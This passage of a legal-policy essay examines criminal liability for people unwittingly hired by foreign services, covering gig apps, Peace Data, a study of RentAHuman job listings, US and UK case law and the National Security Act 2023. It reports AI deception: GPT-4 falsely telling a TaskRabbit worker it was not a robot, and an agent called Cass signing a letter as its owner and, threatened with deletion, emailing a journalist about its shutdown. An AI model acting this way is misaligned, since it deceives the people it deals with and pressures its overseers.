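This is partly right, because anyone who has read that policy knows that a government could be behind a task. But the policy covers tasks about the price of a cup of coffee as well as tasks about the location of a mosque, so it doesn't help a contributor decide which to refuse.

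One contributor in Afghanistan did refuse some tasks. The app offered him several that involved photographing Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked repeatedly, and he left them alone because he thought they might involve spying. A task typically paid about 25 cents, or roughly 20p, so even a slight suspicion was enough reason to refuse. If knowingly helping a hostile service carries an expected loss of £5,000, as in the earlier example of the £200 job, a 20p task stops being worth the risk once the chance that it serves such a service passes one in 25,000, even if the worker places no value on their time. People who take tasks at these rates are presumably not thinking about the risk at all.

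Contributors in Ukraine ran into trouble without doing anything that looked like spying. In 2019 some of them photographed fields around Odessa and Kyiv for a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to check whether software could tell barley from wheat in satellite images. Armed soldiers chased one contributor away because his field was next to a military checkpoint. The Journal's account appears in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*. In 2022 Premise's contributors in Ukraine were accused of being Russian agents who used the app to help target strikes, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. A contributor who wanted to clear himself couldn't have used the app to show who the client was.

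### Writers who knew their subject but not their publisher

Peace Data, by contrast, lied to its workers. It presented itself in 2020 as a non-profit news site and hired freelance journalists to write for it. On 1 September, Facebook and Twitter, acting on a tip from the FBI, exposed it as a Russian operation. *IRA Again*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, reports that Facebook attributed the accounts promoting the site to people linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm". Jack Stubbs reported for Reuters that the site's three permanent staff were invented and their portraits computer-generated.

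More than twenty journalists learned that day who they had been writing for. One of them, Laura Walters, later co-wrote *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020), which describes people who needed money or a first byline during the pandemic. *Duped by Russia, freelancers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (Reuters, 2020) is based on interviews with six of the writers. The fee was up to $250 an article, and all the writers Reuters contacted said they hadn't known about the Russian backing.

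They had careers to protect, so their word alone wouldn't settle whether they knew who was hiring them, but the emails help. Walters had written an article about Chinese political influence in New Zealand that mentioned Russia's interference in the 2016 American election. In June, an invented manager called Alice Schultz wrote to thank her and marvelled at how countries like China "(or Russia)" meddle in strong democracies. Walters had already delivered the work by then, so keeping up the pretence would have been pointless if she had known about it.

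Some of the writers were uneasy before the exposure. One told Reuters that the editors kept asking for more politics "with a particular spin". Wanless and Walters list other warning signs, including new and nearly empty social media profiles, unsolicited approaches and payment by PayPal. Most of these signs would also fit the many small, disorganised websites with strong opinions.

The journalists knew what they were writing, and some of it was honest work that they could have sold elsewhere. But they were wrong about the publisher, and so didn't realise that their bylines were there to make the site look genuine. The tactic doesn't seem to have worked very well, since 96 per cent of the 323 articles checked had fewer than a hundred shares on social media and two-thirds had fewer than ten.

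### When software posts the job

During safety tests that OpenAI described in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha. The worker asked whether the client was a robot, and the model replied that it was not and that it had a vision impairment.

Three years later, on 1 February 2026, the software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The jobs are errands that software can't do, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending an event.

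Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, made the first systematic count of what the site's users asked for. On 20 February, the two independent researchers downloaded the 303 job listings then public. Each listing had an identifier showing how it was posted. People using the website in a browser had apparently posted 204 of them. Another 52 came through an API key, which lets a program post directly, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. These two programmatic channels together accounted for 99 listings, about a third of the total.

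A separate field was supposed to show what kind of client had posted the job. It read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Mehta and Deshkumar say the field defaulted to "human", so nobody need have lied. But a careful worker who checked it before accepting a job would have felt more confident without learning anything about who was hiring.

The median price was $25 per worker, leaving out two joke listings at around a million dollars. Each researcher then read all 303 listings separately and marked each one as relevant to security or not. They settled disagreements by discussion and counted a listing as harmless if they couldn't agree. They sorted the suspect listings into six categories.

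| Type of task | Listings | Median pay |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as someone else at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Checking people, places or facts | 12 | $10 |
| Following or promoting on social media | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Sign-ups through referral links | 5 | $4 |

The median price of all the listings was $25, and most of the abusive ones were cheaper. The study's abstract mistakenly gives $25 as the median for the abusive tasks.

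The category "relevant to security" is broad. Seven of the listings in the third row asked workers to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also put in this category a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A more worrying listing asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them face to face.

For the agreement between the two readers, Mehta and Deshkumar report a kappa of 0.86 on the first decision and 0.81 on the choice of category. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

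κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first figure can't be right. The readers disagreed on 24 of the 303 listings, so they agreed on 92.1 per cent. Even if each had marked half the listings as suspect, which keeps chance agreement at about its lowest, kappa would be only 0.84. If each had marked about 51, the study's final count, chance agreement would be 72 per cent and kappa about 0.72. That is still respectable, and the mistake doesn't change the main counts. The study also doesn't explain why it has 51 suspect listings but only 35 in the six categories.

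The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules based on signs such as requests to open accounts, contact details outside the platform, or many openings at low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of them suspect and one a false positive. The rule about many openings at low pay flagged 35 on its own, including the false positive.

This result is weaker than it looks, because they wrote the rules after reading the listings and tested them on the same ones. The readers classed two borderline listings as suspect only when they looked again after the rules had flagged them. The test shows that such a filter could have removed most of the crude abuse on the site that month, and apparently nobody was running one. It is unknown how well the filter would work on new listings, or against clients who had learned its rules. It may also be least useful to the workers who most need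 help. A request for a hundred new email accounts ought to make a worker suspicious without any filter, but a filter that checks one listing at a time has little evidence to use if the listing looks ordinary.

### What the count leaves open

People may have decided to post some of the 99 listings. A person can use an API key, and somebody may be supervising an agent that posts through the other channel. Some listings show signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, under three names, including "Claude". Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person would probably have noticed. But a person with a short script could have produced either pattern. Mehta and Deshkumar call their figure a lower bound because a bot can also operate the website through a browser.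 That is fair for automated posting, but the number of listings where an AI agent decided to hire somebody could be higher or lower than 99.

Few of the jobs seem to have been done. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing. So the $25 is a listed price and may have little to do with what anyone earned.

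The data are also a single snapshot of a site less than three weeks old. More than half the listings dated from its launch week, and the programmatic share fell to about 24 per cent afterwards. It is unclear whether a market for AI agents attracts more abuse than one for people. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site with human clients. The figure here was 17 per cent, though the studies counted differently.

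The study did not include interviews with the workers, so it establishes what the listings displayed but not what applicants believed. Some people who applied to a site that advertises AI employers must have assumed they were dealing with one. A listing for a 3D modeller to design a robot's shell was written in the agent's voice ("I need a body"), but its official label was still "human".

### RentAHuman since February, and an agent called Cass

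RentAHuman has outlasted its initial novelty and joined the Spring 2026 batch of the start-up investor Y Combinator, whose company page, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three. The company now uses the site to collect data for AI and robotics firms, and for experiments such as an AI-managed laundromat. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of the launch and now claims more than 787,000 profiles on its front page, so about two-thirds of the sign-ups came in the first fortnight. It also invites visitors to the page to post any task themselves. The share of human clients may therefore have changed a good deal since February.

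JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* describes how an Iranian lawyer signed up for the platform and learned during registration that jobs weren't available in Iran. The lawyer's commentary is mostly about who is legally responsible for an agent's instructions, but it also shows that the site could screen workers by country while workers had no dependable way to find out what was hiring them.

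There is little evidence from outside RentAHuman on whether agents tell people they are AIs. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes the nearest case from late 2026, which involved no hiring. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass an email account, social media and a payment card for about two weeks. They told it to report a pothole, and it also wrote to Fry's member of parliament and signed the letter with her name, so the recipient couldn't tell from the signature that an AI had written it. Later they told it to sell mugs and threatened to delete it if it hadn't sold one by 9 a.m. It then emailed a newspaper's technology editor and said that it was an AI facing shutdown.

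## Sanctions that require knowledge or intent

The narrowest sanction on collaborators punishes only helpers who knew what they were part of or meant to help the other side. Lawmakers who choose it must still decide whether the helper had to know who the client was, what the job was for, or both. American law sets different requirements for treason and terrorism, so a helper who is innocent of treason could still face twenty years in prison under terrorism law for the same act.

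### Treason

Under the U.S. Constitution, a person commits treason by making war on the United States, or by "adhering" to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. A conviction requires two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court applied the treason clause to a man who had done a few favours for an old friend.

Anthony Cramer was a German-born boiler-room worker in New York. He had once roomed with Werner Thiel and run a delicatessen with him that failed. Thiel went back to Germany in 1941 to help in the war, and in June 1942 he returned by submarine as one of a party of saboteurs. Cramer found a cryptic note under his door, followed its instructions to go to Grand Central Station, and met Thiel there. Over drinks, Cramer guessed that Thiel had come by submarine, but Thiel wouldn't confirm it and promised to explain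 later. Thiel also gave him a money belt holding about $3,600, eighty weeks of Cramer's wages. Cramer took out $200 that Thiel owed him, kept a little in his room in case Thiel needed it, and put the rest in his own safe-deposit box.

A jury convicted Cramer of treason. The trial judge spared him the death penalty because he seemed to have had only "a vague idea" that the visitors had come to spread German propaganda.

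The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a traitor must have actually helped the enemy and intended to betray his country by doing so. Someone who sympathises with the enemy but does nothing is not a traitor, and neither is a worker whose strike at a defence plant weakens the war effort, unless he means to betray his country. Prosecutors had withdrawn the money belt allegation from the jury because they couldn't prove it by the constitutional standard. That left the meetings, which FBI agents had watched, but there was no evidence that Cramer had told the saboteurs anything useful or paid for their drinks.

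Under the opinion, jurors may assume that a man intends the natural consequences of what he does, but only those that someone "possessing his knowledge" would reasonably expect. They therefore have no basis for inferring intent in a helper who knew nothing. The justices also thought treacherous intent was hardest to find where the acts were "trivial and commonplace", as most fragments are. But a jury could have inferred from the money belt that Cramer meant to help, because people don't usually take that much cash from a friend for safekeeping without even a receipt.

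In *Haupt v. United States* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the treason conviction of Hans Haupt, whose son Herbert belonged to a German sabotage operation. Haupt put Herbert up for six days, bought him a Pontiac, and helped him get work at a plant that made parts for a bomb sight. The justices held that this was aid and comfort whether or not Haupt knew about the mission. His knowledge mattered to the question of intent, because if he knew the plans, his purpose of helping the enemy "becomes clear". The trial judge had told the jury to acquit if Haupt meant only to help his son as an individual. But the jurors had also heard that Haupt expected America to lose, and that he would sooner kill his son than send him to fight Germany. They convicted him, and he received a life sentence.

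The salesman who sold Haupt the Pontiac had also helped equip a saboteur. He testified for the prosecution, and nobody suggested that he was a traitor. Treason law can define help this broadly because prosecutors must also prove intent, which protects people like him.

### Material support for terrorism

Treason applies only to people who owe allegiance to the country and help its enemies, so it is of little use against most modern helpers. Congress wrote a broader offence for terrorism, *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, usually called section 2339B of the U.S. Code. It carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies. "Material support" means almost any property or service, including lodging, transport and training, though not medicine or religious materials. The helper must know that the American government has designated the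 organisation as terrorist, or that the organisation engages or has engaged in terrorism.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) decided whether someone who knowingly helps a designated terrorist group must know or intend anything more to be convicted. The plaintiffs, who included a human rights group and a retired judge, knew whom they wanted to help. They hoped to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. They argued that when the support was speech, prosecutors should have to prove an intent to further the group's crimes.

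Six justices disagreed, reasoning that Congress had chosen to require knowledge of the organisation's connection to terrorism. Section 2339A, a neighbouring offence, covers people who know or intend that their support will be used for particular violent crimes, but Congress hadn't copied those words into 2339B. The majority also accepted Congress's finding that any contribution helps such groups to commit violence, partly because they don't keep their peaceful and violent activities separate. The three dissenters would have allowed convictions for speech only where the speaker knew or intended that it would assist terrorism.

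Section 2339B requires a helper to know which organisation he is helping, but not the purpose of his work. If he knows that his client is the PKK, he has no defence in having seen only one harmless-looking fragment of the job. A helper who has dealt only with a cutout, and doesn't know which organisation the cutout represents, has a complete defence because he lacks the one piece of knowledge the offence requires.

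### Economic helpers after the Second World War

Most of the helpers tried in Belgium after the war could not claim this kind of ignorance. Article 115 of the Belgian penal code made delivering goods to the enemy punishable by death. A manufacturer who sold to the German army in an occupied country could hardly say he didn't know who the customer was.

In Belgium, the argument was about which deliveries to Germany were excusable. Luyten's *The Belgian Economic Elite and the Punishment of Economic Collaboration* describes how the Galopin committee, an informal group of bankers and heads of holding companies, drew up a code of conduct on producing for Germany, which key industries more or less followed. After the war, the judiciary rejected the political role the committee had given itself. The courts seem to have been mainly concerned with whether an industrialist had good enough reasons for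 producing, since what he knew was seldom in doubt.

*Prosecution, Society and Politics* reports that there was no general public anger at how businessmen had behaved. People did attack employers who had worked exclusively for the German army or had mistreated their workers, along with grocers and innkeepers whom they accused of black-market dealing. Exclusive work for the army is a crude but reasonable test of knowledge, because a firm with only one customer can't lose track of where its goods go, as a firm that also sells to civilians might.

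In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg heard a war-crimes case against three Germans accused of supplying poison gas to concentration camps. They had served their own government, so they were not collaborators in the usual sense. The gas they sold, Zyklon B, had a legitimate use, because the army needed it to kill lice. *The Zyklon B Case* records that they were charged with supplying gas that was used to kill prisoners, "well knowing" that it was to be so used, which means that knowing the SS was the customer would not have been enough.

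Most of the evidence of knowledge came from the firm's staff. A bookkeeper said he had seen a report in which the owner, Bruno Tesch, proposed killing people with the gas as one would kill vermin. A stenographer said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that people were being gassed. Tesch denied both claims, and his lawyer argued that the quantities of gas were normal for disinfecting large camps. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death and acquitted the firm's gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. Drosihn had argued both that he didn't know and that he had no control over the sales, so the acquittal alone doesn't show which argument persuaded the court.

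The bookkeeper and the stenographer said they had also known, but prosecutors called them as witnesses. Even when guilt depends on knowledge, prosecutors choose which of the people who knew to charge.

### Innocent agents

Criminal law has long held a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime responsible as if he had committed it himself. The helper is called an innocent agent, someone who carries out a crime for another without the guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes a textbook passage in which "the physical actor is treated as a puppet", and gives the example of *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. A man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife was an innocent agent, so the court convicted the husband of murder.

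The second case, *Cogan and Leak*, is from the 1970s. Leak led his drunken friend Cogan to believe that Leak's wife consented to sex with Cogan, when Leak knew that she did not. A jury convicted Cogan of rape, although Krook writes that prosecutors never charged him. The jurors accepted that he had believed she consented, but found that he had no reasonable grounds for this belief. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because an honest belief was then a defence even if it was unreasonable. It upheld Leak's conviction for his part in the rape.

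Cogan's acquittal is much harder to accept than the wife's in the older case. She had no reason to suspect the apple, whereas he could have found out from the woman in front of him that she did not consent. Parliament later required a belief in consent to be reasonable, moving the law from actual to constructive knowledge.

In both cases the law could excuse the ignorant person and still punish the crime, because the police could reach the man responsible. The threat of punishment also had a chance of deterring that man, because he knew everything. In the earlier formula, a penalty deters a person only if q, his estimate of the chance that he is doing something punishable, and p, the chance of conviction, are both well above zero. Saunders was certain he was doing something punishable and had good reason to fear conviction. A handler in Moscow is just as certain of what he is doing, but he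 may have almost no chance of standing trial. By fooling a helper into doing the work, he shifts the risk to someone who is easy to arrest but has a q of zero, so the penalty cannot deter the helper.

If the two women who killed Kim Jong-nam did believe they were taking part in a prank, the law of innocent agency would hold the men who recruited them responsible for the murder. But the four North Korean suspects had left Malaysia on the morning of the killing.

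### Wilful blindness

A knowledge requirement would be easy to evade if a helper could avoid finding out. Courts address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness. The usual American statement of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by a French rival, SEB, and copied everything but its cosmetic features to make a fryer for sale in America. It chose a model made for a foreign market, which carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's, and he missed the patent. The offence of inducing others to infringe a patent required knowledge that the sales were infringing, and Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent until the lawsuit.

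The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if two things are true:

1. He believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. He takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A jury could find that Pentalpha met both parts of the test. The justices made the test harder to meet than recklessness (knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk) or negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed). Although this was a civil case, they took the test from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court had adopted some version of it.

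The first condition excuses anyone who never suspected anything. The Figure Eight workers who labelled satellite pictures for the Pentagon's drone project would easily be excused, since they had no particular reason to think of drones. The Toloka worker who could see the name NTechLab but had never heard of it would be excused too. The test depends on what the workers actually believed, so it doesn't matter that they could have looked further.

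The second condition excuses many people who did suspect. The TaskRabbit worker tried to find out by asking whether his client was a robot, and the model lied to him. More awkwardly, the condition also seems to excuse a worker who has strong suspicions and takes the job anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because it didn't require active efforts to avoid knowing. Krook suggests that a gig worker with a "don't ask questions" approach might have a guilty mind through wilful ignorance, but under the American test, failing to ask is probably not enough.

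A legislature that wants to convict such a worker could borrow from the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the worker deliberately avoided learning the truth, and a helper who asked and honestly believed a false answer would still be acquitted.

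Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge." He argued that judges shouldn't extend a statute to people just because they are as blameworthy as those it names. He also doubted that willfully blind people are always as blameworthy as those who know, since that may depend on why they stayed blind. A lawmaker can meet the first objection by writing willful blindness into the statute, which also gives helpers better warning.

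### One flat under three laws

Suppose an American letting agent finds a flat for a client at her usual commission. The client works for an organisation on the terrorist list. Suppose also that the organisation is fighting for a country at war with the United States, so that the law of treason is relevant too. Two of its members live in the flat while they prepare an attack. Letting a flat is lawful, but here it gave the members real help, like the shelter Haupt gave his son. Whether the agent has committed a crime depends on what she knew or intended.

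| What she knew or wanted | Treason | Support for a known crime (2339A) | Support for a known group (2339B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected nothing | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Thought there was a small chance that the client belonged to the group, and didn't ask | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Thought it very likely, and took steps to avoid finding out | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
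| Knew the group, but thought the flat was for its welfare work | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Knew the group and the plan, and wanted the commission | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew both, and wanted only to house her brother, who was one of the two | Not guilty, if the jury believes her | Guilty | Guilty |

In the third row, she only has a suspicion about who the client is, which isn't knowledge of a planned attack. The charge in Hamburg would give roughly the same results as section 2339A, because it also depended on knowing how the help would be used. In the first row, the law of innocent agency would treat her as the client's instrument, which is of some use if the police find the client.

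The flat and the rent are the same in every row. A prosecutor who can prove only that she let the flat and that terrorists lived there has no case under any of these laws.

### Why require knowledge at all

The usual justification for requiring knowledge or intent is blame. Criminal penalties can take away a person's liberty or life, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability, notes that societies therefore mostly reserve them for people who did wrong deliberately. A woman hanged for a murder she thought was a television prank would die for somebody else's crime. Some ignorant people are careless, as Cogan was, and carelessness also deserves blame, though less of it. That is a reason to create a lesser offence rather than to convict careless people as collaborators.

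A knowledge requirement also ensures that people have had some warning. In Humanitarian Law Project, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a criminal law must give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits, and that the knowledge requirement made section 2339B less vague. Someone who knows that her client is a terrorist group has reason to check the law before she helps it, but a landlord who thinks she is renting to an ordinary tenant has no more reason to check than she would with anyone else.

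The knowledge requirement matters to an economy mainly because couriers, letting agents and banks serve thousands of strangers whose plans they don't know. In 2014 American prosecutors charged FedEx over its deliveries for illegal online pharmacies. They said officials had repeatedly warned the company. But FedEx had given these customers the same service as everyone else, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. By contrast, the managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had staff rewrite prostitution advertisements to disguise them, and a jury convicted three executives. Just Security concludes from such cases that ordinary accomplice liability usually requires purposeful help, and that even knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough. Section 2339B is stricter than this general rule.

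Checking every tenant would be expensive. If, for example, one letting in 100,000 provides a safehouse and a proper check costs £20, the checks would cost £2 million for each safehouse found, even if they never missed one. That may be worth paying to stop a bombing, but it is surely too much to stop somebody photographing a depot. Some honest tenants will also lose flats because they have foreign names or unusual jobs.

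### The reward for keeping helpers ignorant

The main weakness of a knowledge requirement is that it gives hirers a reason to deceive the people they hire, and harsher penalties for knowing helpers strengthen that reason. In the earlier example, because of the penalty, a woman who was sure that the job served a foreign service would want £5,000 more for it than a woman who suspected nothing. Keeping her ignorant is therefore worth up to £5,000 to the hirer. If Parliament doubled the sentence, it would be worth up to £10,000.

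One reply is that ignorant helpers are less useful. A helper who doesn't know there is a secret has no reason to keep it, and she may describe the job to her friends or to a policeman. She can't use her judgement if the plan goes wrong, because she doesn't know the plan. And no story can make some jobs, such as arson, look innocent. Despite these limits, a hirer can still use unwitting helpers for many tasks, such as taking photographs, delivering parcels and renting flats.

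A second reply is that legislators can reduce helpers' ignorance, for example by warning people, so that anyone who continues afterwards does so knowingly. This works only if the warning reaches the helper and applies to the task she is doing.

The best reply is probably that intelligence services would deceive their helpers anyway. They used cutouts long before section 2339B existed, mainly so that a captured helper could reveal little. If the men who recruited the two women in Kuala Lumpur did lie to them, it is hard to believe they did so because of the mental element in Malaysian murder law. For hirers like these, the extra incentive to deceive may change very little.

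A knowledge requirement could matter more for hirers who don't already have reasons to hide their identity. Most of Figure Eight's clients chose to stay anonymous even though they had no sanction to avoid. When anonymity has so few drawbacks for clients, even a small legal advantage could persuade the rest to choose it.

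## Sanctions that reach people who should have known

Lawmakers can make deception less useful to hirers by also punishing helpers who should have seen through it. Helpers then have a reason to ask questions, because ignorance may not protect them, and prosecutors no longer have to prove what a helper was thinking. But courts may convict people who were honestly fooled. Britain accepted that risk in 2023 for most of its new offences aimed at spies and saboteurs. Other laws go further, and the strictest allow regulators to fine firms that neither knew nor had reason to know.

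### Three sections of the 2023 Act

Section 3 of the *National Security Act 2023* contains two offences of assisting a foreign intelligence service. A person commits the first by doing anything intended to materially assist the service's activities in the UK. The second covers conduct that is "likely to materially assist" the service, even without intent, if the person knows this or, "having regard to other matters known to them", ought reasonably to know it. A helper who should have known faces the same maximum sentence as one who meant to help, 14 years in prison.

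The second offence is very broad. As Hall points out, prosecutors don't have to show any contact between the helper and the service. The definition of a foreign intelligence service covers any "person" who does intelligence work for a foreign power as part of their functions, which could include a police officer or a private contractor. It is harder to say whether it could include an AI agent. The help doesn't have to concern spying either. Hall gives the example of a researcher who publishes AI code because he believes in open collaboration. He might be at risk if the code is likely to help a foreign service hack British computers.

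Section 17 makes it an offence to accept a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the recipient knows, or on the same test ought to know, where it came from. The maximum sentence is 14 years for accepting a benefit and 10 for agreeing to accept one. Hall thinks Parliament wanted to make prosecutors' work easier, since they can trace a payment through bank statements even when they can't put the spying itself into evidence. The section excludes reasonable payment for lawful goods and services, so a taxi driver who charges an intelligence officer the normal fare doesn't commit this offence, even if he knows who his passenger is.

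Section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023* sets out the "foreign power condition", which is an element of offences including spying and sabotage. A person meets the condition if he acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows, or ought to know, that he is doing so. He also meets it if he intends to benefit a foreign power, even one that is unaware of him.

Section 31 is evidently meant to cover helpers who work through intermediaries or do only part of a larger task. The helper's relationship with the foreign power can be indirect, for example through several companies, and his act can be part of a longer course of conduct that other people complete. But he must still know, or have reason to know, that the conduct as a whole is for a foreign power.

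### "Having regard to other matters known to them"

The government added these eight words in the House of Lords. According to Hall, ministers wanted to make clear that the law would not apply to people who acted unwittingly and were told afterwards that they should have known.

The qualifier limits the facts that a jury can hold against the helper. Suppose Germany had expelled the birdwatcher's business contact for spying, and a newspaper had reported it. The jury should take the report into account only if the birdwatcher had read it, even if a more careful man would have looked the contact up. The test therefore doesn't impose a general duty to investigate clients, so it would protect a gig worker who sees a client's name on the screen but has never heard of the company.

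The qualifier gives much less protection to a helper who has the facts and fails to connect them. The man who buys the binoculars knows that his contact is foreign and the birds are next to a military airfield. Hall asks whether the man ought to know that he is working for a foreign power just because other people would have realised it.

The embassy flat is a harder case still. The clue is that ordinary diplomats have other ways of finding somewhere to live. The Act doesn't settle whether this is one of the "other matters" that the helper must actually know, or whether the jury can assume that a reasonable person would know it. Somebody who knows nothing about embassies is not guilty on the first reading, but may be on the second. Hall seems to expect the second, since he worries about a helper who doesn't realise what a reasonable person would.

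### Hall's doubts and the government's reply

Hall doubts that the qualifier does what ministers promised. He finds it hard to give "reasonably" any meaning without judging the helper by an outside standard. Once the jury has considered the facts the helper knew, the helper's naivety seems to matter only to the decision to prosecute and the length of the sentence. Hall thinks this could be unjust. The law can expect high standards from someone who drives a car or picks up a gun without checking whether it is loaded, but a person who does an apparently innocent favour hasn't chosen to do anything dangerous.

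The government's own documents didn't clarify what "ought reasonably to know" means. One gave turning a blind eye as an example. But courts already treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so if the phrase covered nothing else, it would add nothing to the word "knows", and judges usually assume that Parliament added words for a reason.

Hall suggests two remedies, depending on how the Act works in practice. Parliament could delete "reasonably", or it could create a defence for a defendant who did not in fact suspect the matter in question. Deleting "reasonably" might change little, because "ought" also implies an objective standard.

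The defence would be clearer. The man with the binoculars would go free if the jury thought he might have suspected nothing. If the defence worked like the existing ones in section 3, he would only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors would then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. That would bring back some of the difficulty of proving what a person was thinking, though suspicion is easier to prove than knowledge. But little deterrence would be lost, because the threat of prison can't influence the people the defence is meant to protect.

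Hall raises a separate problem about ordinary trade, using the example of a shopkeeper who sells long-range binoculars to an embassy contact. The shopkeeper accepts that he should have known from earlier dealings that the man worked in intelligence, but he believed the man was also a genuine birdwatcher. Section 3 has a defence for activities to which the British government has agreed. This might cover a taxi ride to an ordinary meeting, but it is hard to see how it would cover binoculars for spying on an airbase. Since section 17 exempts fair payment for lawful goods, Hall sees little reason to convict the shopkeeper under section 3 if he honestly believed nothing sinister was happening. Hall invited the government to explain how section 3 was meant to work in such cases.

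The Home Office replied in *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), a letter of 16 December from Dan Jarvis, the security minister. Jarvis wrote that the taxi driver example "illustrates the importance of prosecutorial discretion" and that the government would keep the matter under review. He didn't discuss the two remedies, although Hall hadn't formally recommended them.

Prosecutorial discretion is a real safeguard. The Attorney General must consent to any prosecution under the Act, and in Hall's experience, prosecutors have generally used similarly broad terrorism laws well. He suspects they will decline to charge many naive people because of how they expect a jury to react. But the police can arrest a person and search his home before any prosecutor decides, and discretion doesn't help a shopkeeper know in advance whether he is allowed to make the sale.

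### The same test for designated bodies

The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 extends the test to helpers of organisations that the Home Secretary has designated. In a separate report in May 2025, Hall found the 2023 Act less effective against proxies than against intelligence services. The new offences of assisting a designated body and taking benefits from it closely follow sections 3 and 17 of the 2023 Act, and both apply to people who ought reasonably to have known. The government's factsheet, *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026), gives a maximum sentence of 14 years for the new offences. The first list, according to *First groups designated as threat to national security* (2026), included the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right, which few potential helpers are likely to have heard of.

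The Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) state expressly that a person can commit the offence of assisting a designated body without knowing that it is designated. The American offence, Section 2339B, is more lenient towards a helper who knows of neither the designation nor the group's terrorism. In Britain, someone who knows his client's name but missed the announcement has no excuse, although designation is partly meant to warn the public.

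The notes give two examples of people who might be guilty because of what they ought to have known. In one, the manager of a block of flats knows that a journalist who lives there is in danger from a foreign power, and she has warned him about strangers asking for her address. A man who says he is delivering a package asks for the address, and the manager, although suspicious, confirms it. The man breaks in that evening and attacks her. In the other, a stranger offers somebody £1,000 online to burn down a media station's offices. The stranger gives no reason, but the recruit is "aware of other information" indicating that a designated body is paying.

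The manager actually suspects something, so he could not use Hall's proposed defence, and the arsonist has information that points to the client. The Home Office could therefore have reached both with a narrower law that protected people who suspected nothing. Its examples don't show why the law has to reach the man with the binoculars.

Some people may be at risk even though they are not deceived. The *Note on Receipt of Information* (2026), which Hall wrote as Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation while the bill was before Parliament, discusses aid agencies that work in territory controlled by a designated body. Information counts as a material benefit, so an agency that accepted a map of landmines could commit the offence. It would know who had provided the map, so a stricter knowledge requirement would not help it. Hall proposed a defence for people with a reasonable excuse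 for obtaining information about activity abroad, but he was wary of a general exemption because hostile states might use aid work as cover.

### Who knew what in Leyton

On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to two warehouses in Leyton, east London, that companies used to send aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had ordered the attack. The case produced the first convictions under the 2023 Act for activity linked to a foreign state. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) are unusually precise about what each man knew and when.

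Dylan Earl had contacted Wagner on Telegram and knew why it had chosen the warehouses. He offered the job to Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Mensah, and Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena. None of the four knew the purpose of the fire until afterwards. Mensah later told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* lists the main convictions and sentences.

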